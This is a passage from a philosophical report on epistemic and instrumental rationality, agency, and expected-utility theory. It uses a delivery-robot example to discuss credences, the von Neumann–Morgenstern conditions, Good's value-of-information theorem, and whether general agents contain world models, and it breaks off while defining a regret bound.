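# Epistemic and instrumental rationality in agents, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern model of them

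## Beliefs, goals and the two kinds of rationality

Philosophers apply standards of rationality to both what an agent believes and what it does. An epistemically rational agent forms and revises its beliefs as evidence and consistency require, while an instrumentally rational agent chooses what serves its goals, given its beliefs. Decision theorists combine the two in a formal model that assigns numbers to the strength of an agent's beliefs and the worth of outcomes, then uses both to determine which option the agent should take. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles fit such a model exactly when they meet a short list of conditions. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether an agent has to meet those conditions, whether it needs anything like beliefs and goals at all, and how much the theorem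 reveals about artificial systems.

### Agents, beliefs and goals

In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour can usefully be explained by what it represents about the world and what it is trying to bring about. We can explain why a woman crosses the road by her belief that there is a postbox on the other side and her desire to post a letter, whereas we can explain why a stone rolls downhill without mentioning beliefs or desires. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" for an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Shanahan (2024), discussing conversational programs built on large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text), uses it liberally while admitting that it has anthropomorphic overtones. The next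 section discusses how rational a thing must be to count as an agent.

To believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that this need not involve thinking about it, since most adults believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, calls belief a purely representational attitude "in some sense", because attributing a belief to someone only describes how she takes the world to be, not how she feels or whether she is justified. Goals relate to the world differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likens beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. If I believe the door is shut when it is open, my belief is false and I should change it. But my desire for the open door to be shut isn't false, and the natural remedy is to shut the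 door.

These descriptions fit people most easily, but beliefs and goals can be understood more broadly. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind characterise mental states by their causal roles in the system that has them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises the role of belief and desire in one rule: someone who desires that P, and believes that doing Q will bring P about, will do Q, all else being equal. An *analogue* of a belief is a state that plays the role of a belief, in that the system uses it to work out what is true and what its actions would lead to. An analogue of a goal is a state that steers the system towards some results and away from others. The system need not be conscious or use words.

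The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes a robot that stores, in machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. The stored sentence is a candidate for a belief because the robot retrieves it when someone asks what water consists of, and reasons with it. A copy that the robot could never use would not be a candidate. The format matters less, and some philosophers think that human beliefs are stored more like a map than like sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast, with no further inference.

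It is hard to say how simple an organism can be and still have these analogues. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria have no full-fledged beliefs because they lack an integrated set of such systems and cannot learn by association. He thought that exactly how much structure a belief needs was largely a question of terminology. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes the systems people converse with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-", like the word "analogue", lets us discuss what a system will do without first settling whether it has a mind.

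### A robot with a parcel

The running example is a delivery robot that can take either of two routes. If it takes the bridge, the parcel arrives on time if the bridge is open and never arrives if it is closed. If it takes the long road, the parcel is certain to arrive an hour late.

The robot does not know whether the bridge is open, so a yes-or-no belief would describe its position badly. A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open. Its credence that the bridge is closed is then 0.1, by the rule that credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case should add up to 1. The case for that rule comes later.

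An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. "The parcel arrives an hour late" is enough if the robot cares only about the delivery. If it also cared about its battery, the description would need to include the charge left at the end.

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of a holiday in Amsterdam make up a lottery. So does taking the bridge, which gives on-time delivery with probability 0.9 and no delivery with probability 0.1. The long road is a lottery with a single outcome at probability 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but most agents have to estimate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit.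 She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge how far they apply to the day in question. The robot's 0.9 is likewise its own estimate.

*Preference* is the relation "at least as good as, according to the agent", and the other comparisons are defined from it. An agent *strictly prefers* A to B if it considers A at least as good as B but does not consider B at least as good as A. It is *indifferent* between them if it considers each at least as good as the other. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills should strictly prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. If a small bonus like this does not settle the choice, the agent was not indifferent between the original options but had what philosophers call a *preferential gap*. Whether rational agents may have such gaps matters later in this report.

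Some economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice, but most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. The distinction matters here because a system can pick one of two things without ranking them.

The last notion is *expected value*, the sum of the values of a lottery's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 25 dollars, though it never pays 25 dollars. When the values are utilities, numbers that represent an agent's preferences, the sum is the lottery's *expected utility*. For a lottery L that yields outcome *o*₁ with probability *p*₁, *o*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on, with *u* giving the utility of each outcome:

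EU(L) = *p*₁ × *u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*(*o*₂) + …

Suppose that, for the robot, delivery on time is worth 1, delivery an hour late 0.85, and no delivery 0. These numbers are assumed for now; the section on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows where they could come from.

| | Bridge open (credence 0.9) | Bridge closed (credence 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | on time: 1 | no delivery: 0 |
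| Take the long road | an hour late: 0.85 | an hour late: 0.85 |

The expected utility of taking the bridge is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The expected utility of the long road is 0.85, whatever the state of the bridge. Given its own utilities and probability estimate, the robot does better to take the bridge.

The two options are close in value, so a change in either the robot's credence or its preferences could reverse the choice. If a flood warning lowers the credence to 0.8, the bridge is worth 0.8 and the long road 0.85, so the robot should take the long road even though its preferences haven't changed. If the credence stays at 0.9 but the customer hardly minds waiting, so that late delivery is worth 0.95, the robot should also take the long road, this time with no change in its beliefs.

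### The two standards

The robot could go wrong in two different ways. The fault would be epistemic if its camera showed a barrier across the bridge but its credence stayed at 0.9. The fault would be instrumental if it held a credence of 0.9, valued the outcomes as in the table, and still took the long road.

In a passage reproduced in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes a rational believer roughly as one who believes what her evidence strongly supports and does not believe what her evidence makes improbable. Kelly was arguing against W. V. Quine, who had called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering", the technology of finding truth. If Quine is right, epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality applied to one particular end. Kelly replies that an agent may lack that end and still be epistemically rational.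 For example, a passenger with no interest in football glances at a screen and sees the score. She now has excellent evidence for a belief that serves none of her purposes, but it would be odd to say that the evidence therefore has no bearing on what she should believe. This reply seems to me a good one as far as the definitions go, and it is why the two standards have separate names here. It leaves open whether an agent with goals will need accurate beliefs to reach them.

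Way's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates instrumental rationality with someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no means to her end. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an end. If ends are whatever a person desires, people constantly leave ends unpursued without being irrational. For example, someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film can't do both. Many writers therefore apply the requirement to take means to one's ends to intentions rather than desires, since intending to do both would be irrational. In decision theory, the agent instead compares whole outcomes, finishing the paper and missing the film against seeing the film and leaving the paper unfinished, so her preference already takes both desires into account.

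*What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* gives "Bayesian" as the usual name for an agent that meets both standards in their mathematical form. Such an agent's beliefs conform to a coherent probability distribution, and its decisions maximise the expectation of a coherent utility function. According to the essay, nobody can carry out the full calculation on most real problems.

### Coherence and reasons

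An agent can fit its means to its ends perfectly and still have no good reason to do what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives two examples. In the first, a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix it with tonic and drink it coheres with her desire and her belief, but if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to drink it. In the second, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do so by pressing a button. He has made no mistake of fact. He ought to press the button if reasons derive from desires, but presumably not if they derive from what is of value. His attitudes can count as coherent on either theory.

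The petrol case also shows why it helps to distinguish evidence from truth. The woman's belief that the bottle contains gin is false, but it is epistemically rational if the bottle has a gin label and stands behind a bar. If the bottle stands in a garage and smells of petrol, she believes against her evidence, though her plan is just as coherent.

Philosophers now often call coherence among attitudes structural rationality, and responsiveness to reasons substantive rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with a student who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it. One can see that something is wrong without knowing her grades or whether she would enjoy being a doctor, but one would need to know these things to judge whether medical school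 is a sensible plan. Similarly, a believer in astrology may have beliefs that are consistent with one another but lack evidence for them.

Coherence does not determine which attitude an agent should give up. Suppose a student intends to pass a class and believes that cheating is the only way. As Way observes, it hardly follows that he ought to cheat. Many philosophers conclude that the requirement to be coherent forbids only the combination of intending the end, believing the means necessary and not taking the means. The student can satisfy it by giving up his intention to pass.

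Philosophers disagree about this distinction. Some reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone, and others argue that coherence and responsiveness to available evidence are ultimately the same. Most epistemologists deny that coherent beliefs are enough, so the definition of epistemic rationality used here mentions evidence as well as consistency. Instrumental rationality is a matter of coherence, because it is relative to the beliefs and ends the agent already has. Orthodox expected utility theory also concerns coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory calls it a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. For example, comparing 0.9 with 0.85 does not show whether the robot had grounds for the 0.9, or whether anyone ought to deliver the parcel.

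### Required, expected, or merely describable

One can claim that rationality requires a certain feature, for example choosing by expected utility, that capable agents will in fact have it, or that an observer can describe an agent as if it had it. These three claims sound alike but need different support.

The claim that rationality requires following this rule is about how agents ought to choose. A critic can attack it by finding a case in which a sensible agent breaks the rule, perhaps someone who takes the long road because she will not accept even a small risk of total failure. That people often break the rule is not an objection, just as the number of smokers who fail to quit is not an objection to Way's example.

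The claim that capable agents will choose by expected utility is a prediction. Whether it holds depends on how designers build and train such agents, and on whether departures from the rule have disadvantages that the designers or the agents would notice. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay criticising a common line of argument in AI safety, describes a shift from claims about what rationality requires to predictions about what agents will do. A "money pump" is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for what it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy some condition. Writers on AI safety have used the same arguments to conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. That conclusion also needs an argument that such agents will do what rationality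 requires of them in this respect.

The claim about description is weaker still. Suppose the robot contains no credences or utilities, only a table with the entry "dry day: bridge; flood warning: long road". An observer could still describe it as if it had weighed 0.9 against 0.85 on the dry day and 0.8 against 0.85 after the warning. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia.com article, says the same of people: rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, but they need not calculate it or even have the concept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem likewise shows that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. It does not show that an agent ought to meet the conditions, or that any particular machine does.

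## Must anything that counts as an agent be rational?

Some philosophers hold that a completely irrational agent is impossible, because nothing could have beliefs and goals without some rationality. This is a claim about concepts, like the claim that no bachelor is married. If it is true, we can know that every agent is rational to some degree without studying any of them, since anything too irrational would not be an agent. How much rationality an agent needs is then an important question. One argument for the claim starts from how we work out what others believe and want, and another starts from what it is to have a goal.

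### Making sense of behaviour

In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and watches her run to the photograph. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) uses this plan to show how we predict one another. Holmes assumes that his opponent wants to keep the photograph, and that she believes smoke means fire and fire would destroy it. He also assumes that she will do what makes sense given that desire and those beliefs. Without this second assumption, he would have no reason to expect her to fetch the photograph rather than play the piano.

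Daniel Dennett bases his theory of belief on a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, whatever it is made of.

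Donald Davidson reached a similar view by imagining a "radical interpreter", who has to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of her beliefs. Suppose the speaker utters the same words whenever it rains. The words may mean that it is raining, or that it is dry, in which case she is wrong every time. The interpreter can rule out the second reading only by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent.

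The argument that Davidson and Dennett share goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has beliefs and goals only if an interpreter who knew enough about its behaviour and surroundings could work out what they are.
2. An interpreter can do this only by finding beliefs and goals that make sense of most of what the system does.
3. Beliefs and goals make sense of what a system does only if they mostly fit its situation and one another, and the system mostly acts as they recommend.
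4. So any system with beliefs and goals is mostly rational.

A philosopher who thinks beliefs are inner states can reject the claim about interpreters, since a state could function inside a system even if nobody outside could tell what it was. But functionalists will still reach a similar conclusion, because part of a belief's role is to combine with other beliefs in inference and with desires in action.

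Stephen Stich and Lisa Bortolotti object that we can make sense of people whose beliefs are far from rational. Stich points out that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and that we usually describe these mistakes by ascribing beliefs. Suppose a shopkeeper takes a pound for an 80p apple and gives 10p change. He may think that 100 minus 80 is 10, he may have misread the price, or he may be a cheat. We can find out which by watching him serve other customers, and we needn't conclude that he has no beliefs about money.

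Bortolotti adds that people cling to old opinions and hold superstitions and prejudices, yet we still predict their actions from their beliefs. If a sailor thinks Friday is an unlucky day to leave port, we can predict that he will stay ashore on Friday. She also argues that some irrational beliefs help people to act. People who overrate their abilities, or invent explanations for their choices, feel more competent and coherent than they are, and this keeps them motivated to pursue their goals. She concludes that agents aspire to epistemic rationality but do not need it to be agents.

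These examples show that we can interpret people who are irrational in many ways, but not that we could interpret someone irrational in every way. The sailor has no evidence that Friday is unlucky, but he knows which day it is and that ships can sink, and he stays ashore because he wants to live. If he sailed on Fridays as readily as on any other day, we would have little reason to say that he thought Friday unlucky. So the examples count more against requiring agents to believe what the evidence supports than against requiring them to act on their beliefs.

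### Some useful inferences, but not all

Davidson wrote that to ascribe attitudes to people we must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. Dennett thought that our grounds for ascribing any beliefs at all grow weaker as we discover irrationality. According to Cherniak, both tended to assume that agents must be ideally rational, because they saw that agents need some rationality but did not distinguish this from perfect rationality.

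Cherniak compares three standards. On the weakest, an agent believes whatever it would affirm, and need not infer or do anything as a result. Holmes could then predict what his opponent would say but not where she would run. On the ideal standard, an agent does everything that its beliefs and desires recommend. This would exclude anyone who is ever forgetful or careless, so Holmes would have to conclude that his opponent had no beliefs. Since we do predict people by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, Cherniak concludes that we must be using a standard in between. On this standard, an agent would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires recommend. It must also avoid enough of the actions that they recommend against. Otherwise a creature that moved at random would eventually count as having any beliefs and desires at all.

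The same goes for inference. Suppose someone wants to live, and believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that she will drown if the dam breaks. If she could never put such beliefs together, she could not act on them, and there would be no point in ascribing them to her. So an agent must make some of the inferences that would be useful to it, but it can't make all of them. When Cherniak wrote, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. They had not found out, yet nobody denied that they believed the axioms. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would be finite and would miss some useful inferences.

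Even if agents must be rational, it doesn't follow that they must be ideally rational, just as speaking English requires knowing some English words but not all of them. Something that made no useful inferences would not be an agent, but an agent can miss a great many. Cherniak leaves open whether there is a core of very obvious inferences that every believer must be able to make.

Dennett asked what could guide our choice of a standard of rationality below perfection, and Cherniak answers that it depends on the creature's psychology. Human beings find some inferences harder than others, and someone can miss a hard one and still have beliefs. Memory also matters. If a man has in mind both that he is playing the trumpet and that the landlord will be angry if he does, it would be very odd for him not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. The lapse is ordinary, though, if he learned about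 the landlord last year and hasn't thought of it since. People also keep contradictory beliefs for years because they recall them in different situations and never compare them. An agent therefore has to remove some of its inconsistencies, but not all of them.

We can still criticise an agent that meets this standard. On Cherniak's account, a person ought to make every inference that is sound, within her power and useful by her own standards, and she is at fault if she forgets one. She ought not to try to make every sound inference, since she would waste her life deducing trivialities. She can make far fewer inferences than she ought to and still count as a believer.

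Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, goes further and argues that we should not think of real agents as falling short of an ideal. Decision theorists tell us to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but he thinks that almost nobody has preferences regular enough to yield a utility function, and that often there is no definite list of options to compare. Besides, what helps an agent in one setting can hinder it in another. For example, sticking to plans works well where other people and institutions are predictable, but planning may be futile in a failed state. Cherniak's argument does not depend on this stronger view, because an agent need not meet an ideal even if there is one.

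### Having an end

Immanuel Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains that Kant thought this was true by definition, because to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, and to set oneself to bring something about is to set oneself to use the means.

The argument concerns willing an end, not just wanting it. I may want to be fit and do nothing about it. Suppose a man says he is going to learn Welsh, but never opens a book, turns down free lessons and avoids Welsh speakers. He would perhaps like to speak Welsh, but it is hard to believe that he is trying to learn it. Someone who sees no way of reaching her end is different, because she may intend to act as soon as she finds one.

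The argument seems to prove too much. If it were impossible to will an end without willing the means, nobody could break the rule, and it would be pointless to tell people to follow it. Yet people do seem to break it, as when a man intends to give up smoking and buys cigarettes on the way home. Korsgaard replies that taking the means is a standard that belongs to willing, and that an attempt to will an end can fall short of this standard and still be an attempt, as a badly built house is still a house. Some critics doubt that this works. Leffler (2024) says in *Rationality, Shmationality* that philosophers have often presented this as the main problem for "constitutivists", who explain why norms apply to us by the part those norms play in making us agents.

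It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone who would never take any means to X does not have X as an end. On this view, the smoker can still have quitting as an end, since he may have thrown away his ashtrays and avoided his smoking friends before he gave in. The claim also fits Cherniak's standard, since taking means to an end is one way of doing what one's beliefs and desires recommend.

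Michael Smith has defended a similar view about desires. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, illustrates the usual argument for it with Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to stay healthy. Necessarily, if she wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise is a means to health and is fully rational, she wants to exercise. According to the argument, the best explanation is that her desire to exercise consists in the other desire and the belief, suitably related. Cox thinks this argument fails, though he finds a different one for the same view more promising. Even if it succeeded, the usual argument could not show that agents must be rational, because it assumes that Jane is. Cox notes that a less than fully rational Jane could want health and believe that exercise would bring it, but have no desire to exercise.

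Korsgaard draws a stronger conclusion than any of this supports. She holds that moral demands belong to action in the same way as the demand to take the means to our ends. She also argued earlier, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), that reason can't require us to take those means unless it requires us to have certain ends. Decision theorists usually take an agent's ends as given. The weaker claim about having an end is compatible with both her view and theirs.

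### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects that even if agents necessarily follow certain norms, this gives nobody a reason to follow them. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without whatever makes something an agent. If we tell it that it can't be an agent unless it follows our norms, it can answer that it is happy being a shmagent. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how to play but give you no reason to play.

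Many constitutivists reply that agency differs from chess because we can't opt out of it. A person who asks whether to be an agent is deliberating, and if she decides to stop, she exercises agency in deciding. Leffler accepts that this may hold for those who are already agents, but argues that a being could be a shmagent from the start. It could be intelligent and well informed, and do something very like deliberating, without being committed to the norms in question. It could then ask from outside whether to adopt them.

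Others reply that being an agent is valuable. Leffler answers that being something slightly different might be just as valuable. He points out that a being whose norm was to take the means to its ends except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays would get along about as well as we do. If a burglar threatened to kill your family unless you became irrational, it would be better not to follow the usual norm at all.

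Constitutivists can also reply that they don't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends this reply by arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nothing gave them a reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) likewise argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of the norms comes from.

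Enoch's objection is compatible with the conceptual claim. He can grant that nothing counts as an agent unless it takes some means to its ends, and still deny that this explains why anyone ought to take them. The being that lapses on Tuesdays also seems less strange by Cherniak's standard. An agent need only take some of the means to its ends, so this being still counts as one. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive an exact, exceptionless norm from the concept of an agent.

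### Four borderline cases

Millgram describes an agent as something that stays on course. If he kicks a ball towards his car, a gust of wind may carry it away, but if he walks to the car, he will allow for the wind and step around anyone in his path. By this description a thermostat has a little agency, since it keeps a room warm even when someone opens a window. Dennett was willing to ascribe simple beliefs to thermostats. But the thermostat's supposed belief that the room is cold can only turn on the boiler, and it has no other beliefs to combine with. If a lamp warms the sensor while the room freezes, the boiler stays off, and the thermostat cannot detect the mistake. We can explain all this just as easily from the wiring, so calling the thermostat an agent is not very useful.

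A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient does slightly more. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and turns in a random direction. Its receptors respond to changes in sugar concentration over the last few seconds, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar. This resembles what Millgram calls a feedback-driven agent, which does more of what it is doing when things go well. He notes that such agents are prone to addiction, because a drug can act directly on the signal that things are going well. *E. coli* has a comparable weakness, since it also swims towards certain chemicals that it can't use as food, as the biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s. This makes it hard to say whether its goal is food, sugar or just a rising signal. Its chemical record of recent concentrations is something like a belief,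 but it is far less flexible than the delivery robot's credence that the bridge is open, which could lead the robot to take either route depending on how much it minded being late.

The digger wasp *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. When the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. This happened about forty times. By Cherniak's standard, one missed inference, even a glaring one, does not disqualify the wasp as an agent, though philosophers often cite the experiment as proof that it only seems to act intelligently. We would need to know how well it copes with other obstacles, and whether what it learns in one task affects what it does in another. Fabre also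 reported that wasps from another colony soon gave up the inspection and dragged the cricket straight in.

The last case is a woman who intends to send in her tax form and doesn't. She may not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality points out that a new doctoral student can intend to get the degree without yet intending to submit the final paperwork, because she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes. But suppose the woman knows that today is the last day, still intends to send the form, and watches television instead. It is more natural to say that she willed to send it and failed than to say, on a strict reading of Kant, that she can't really have willed it, especially if she spent the morning looking for her receipts. She is plainly an agent, because her beliefs and goals explain so much else that she does, such as going to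 the kitchen for a snack.

Unless it is broken, the thermostat always does what its supposed goal calls for, while the woman often fails to do what her goals call for. This suggests that we should measure agency by how many different things a system does that we can explain by combining its beliefs with its goals, rather than by how rarely it goes wrong.

### How much rationality this gives

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are much stricter than Cherniak's. One of them requires preferences to be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Davidson doubted that we could ever have clear grounds for saying that someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time. If he was right, transitivity would be part of what it is to have preferences. Cherniak thinks this is false, because the best explanation of what people say and do is often that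 their preferences are inconsistent.

Cherniak has the stronger position. Suppose a man always chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Davidson could say that the man changes his mind between choices, but if the pattern lasts for years, it is simpler to say that his preferences are cyclical. We can still predict what he will drink and explain why he puts the kettle on. He would become unintelligible only if his preferences about nearly everything were cyclical.

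The same is true of credences. Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open and 0.2 that it is closed, which add up to 1.1. When it multiplies and adds as before, the bridge still comes to 0.9, but the long road now comes to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.935, so the robot takes the long road. This is a mistake, since the long road is certain to lead to an outcome that the robot values at 0.85. But we have just explained the mistake by the robot's beliefs and desires, so it is still an agent. If its credences ought to add up to 1, or if a robot that delivers its parcels reliably will have credences that do, the reason must come from something other than the concept of an agent.

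## What reaching goals requires of an agent's beliefs

An agent with false or incoherent credences is still an agent, but it may not reach its goals. Suppose the delivery robot has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open, but the bridge is open only six days in ten. The robot takes the bridge every day, because 0.9 is more than the 0.85 it would get from the long road. On average it gets 0.6, which is 0.25 a day less than the long road would give it. The robot makes no instrumental mistake, since the bridge is the better choice by its own credence.

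Many false credences do no harm, though. With these utilities, the robot should take the bridge whenever the chance that it is open is above 0.85. If the true chance is 0.88, a robot with a credence of 0.95 makes the same choice as one with a credence of 0.88. A robot with a single customer could even store no number, only the fact that the bridge is usually the better choice. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas at the same price. She only needs to know which is more likely to deliver on time, not how likely either is.

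The robot's credence has less room for error when it serves many customers with different preferences. Suppose some hardly mind a late parcel and others mind a great deal, so that the value of late delivery varies from 0 to 1. The robot with a credence of 0.95 now chooses wrongly for every customer who values late delivery at between 0.88 and 0.95. Sunehag and Hutter consider decision makers that have an opinion on every possible contract, where a contract is a list of gains and losses that depend on some event. They prove that if those opinions are consistent in certain ways, the decision maker acts as if it had a probability for each way the event could turn out. But these probabilities only have to fit its choices, so a robot could accept and reject contracts with perfect consistency and still be wrong about the bridge.

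### The value of information

Suppose the robot could also get a free and accurate report on the bridge before it sets off. It has credence 0.9 that the report will be "open" and 0.1 that it will be "closed". If the bridge is open, the robot takes it and gets 1. If the bridge is closed, the robot takes the long road and gets 0.85. Its expected utility with the report is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.985, compared with 0.9 without it. The difference, 0.085, is the value of the information, and the most utility the robot should give up to get it.

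In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone who already has a probability for a hypothesis should bother to make new observations. If an agent chooses now, it has to pick one option and live with it whatever the evidence would have been. If it waits, it can pick the best option for each possible piece of evidence. It could still pick the same option every time, and would then expect exactly what it expects now, so waiting can't be worse. With *e* for a possible piece of evidence, *a* for an option and *p*(*e*) for the agent's credence that it will get *e*:

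Σₑ *p*(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* given *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *p*(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*)

The left side is the expected utility of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of the best option now. The two are equal only if a single option would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be.

Imperfect evidence can be worth a lot or nothing. Suppose that instead of the report the robot has a camera that gives the right reading 90% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. A "closed" reading lowers its credence that the bridge is open from 0.9 to 0.5, so it takes the long road, and its expected utility with the camera is 0.963. A camera that is right only 60% of the time is worthless, because a "closed" reading leaves the robot's credence at 0.857, just above the 0.85 threshold for taking the bridge, so it takes the bridge anyway.

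Good's theorem has several conditions, and free evidence can do harm when one of them fails. One is that the agent will respond to the evidence correctly, by conditionalising. This means that after learning *e*, its new credence in anything equals its old credence in that thing given *e*. Suppose the robot instead trusts its 60% camera completely and takes the long road after every "closed" reading. Its expected utility is then 0.897, slightly less than if it had no camera, so a robot that knew it would respond this way would do better to cover the lens.

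The agent must also choose by expected utility once it has the evidence. The philosopher Lara Buchak showed in 2010 that an agent whose rule for choosing gives extra weight to the worst possibilities may prefer to turn down free evidence. Whether such a rule is irrational depends on the axiom of independence, which a later section discusses.

Looking must also not change anything else the agent cares about. Two farmers on a river might agree to share their losses if one farm floods. If a free and reliable forecast tells everyone beforehand which farm it will be, the luckier farmer will no longer agree, and both may wish the forecast had come later. Similarly, the reader of a detective story may not want to be told the murderer's name, even for free, because not knowing is part of what she enjoys.

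Good's theorem is also about what an agent expects to gain by its own credences, which may differ from what it will actually gain. The robot with a mistaken credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open values the accurate report at 0.085. Since the bridge is actually open six days in ten, the report would raise the robot's average from 0.6 to 0.94, a gain of 0.34. If the robot were certain that the bridge was open, it would see no value in the report, though it would gain just as much from it. So the theorem gives an agent a reason to look for evidence only if the agent is already unsure of something that matters to its choice.

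### The good regulator theorem

Some successful devices don't seem to have beliefs about the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On his view, a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what is in front of it, without representing its surroundings internally.

A 1970 theorem by the control theorists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby appears to rule this out. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to the state of a system to keep some result steady, as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. If the title were true, anything that controls its surroundings well would have to contain a model of them.

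Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *General agents contain world models*, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must, under several strong assumptions, have a deterministic policy. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the results are. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is deterministic if it gives one action for each situation rather than a random mixture. Conant and Ashby interpret the rule itself as a model of the system because it pairs each state with a response.

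But the rule may pair every state with the same response. A doorstop is an excellent regulator because it holds a door at one angle whatever the wind does. Since its response is always the same, we could not learn anything about the wind by studying it. Richens and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. The doorstop does only one thing, so a better theorem about models should concern agents that can do many different things on request.

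### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. They write *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) for the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. These transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of all the transition probabilities, which can be used to simulate the environment and predict what any course of action would lead to.

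The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals are sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has depth 3 because each sequence has three sub-goals.

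An agent, for the purposes of the theorem, is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. It is a general agent if it does reasonably well at every goal up to some depth *n*. "Reasonably well" means that it satisfies a *regret bound*:

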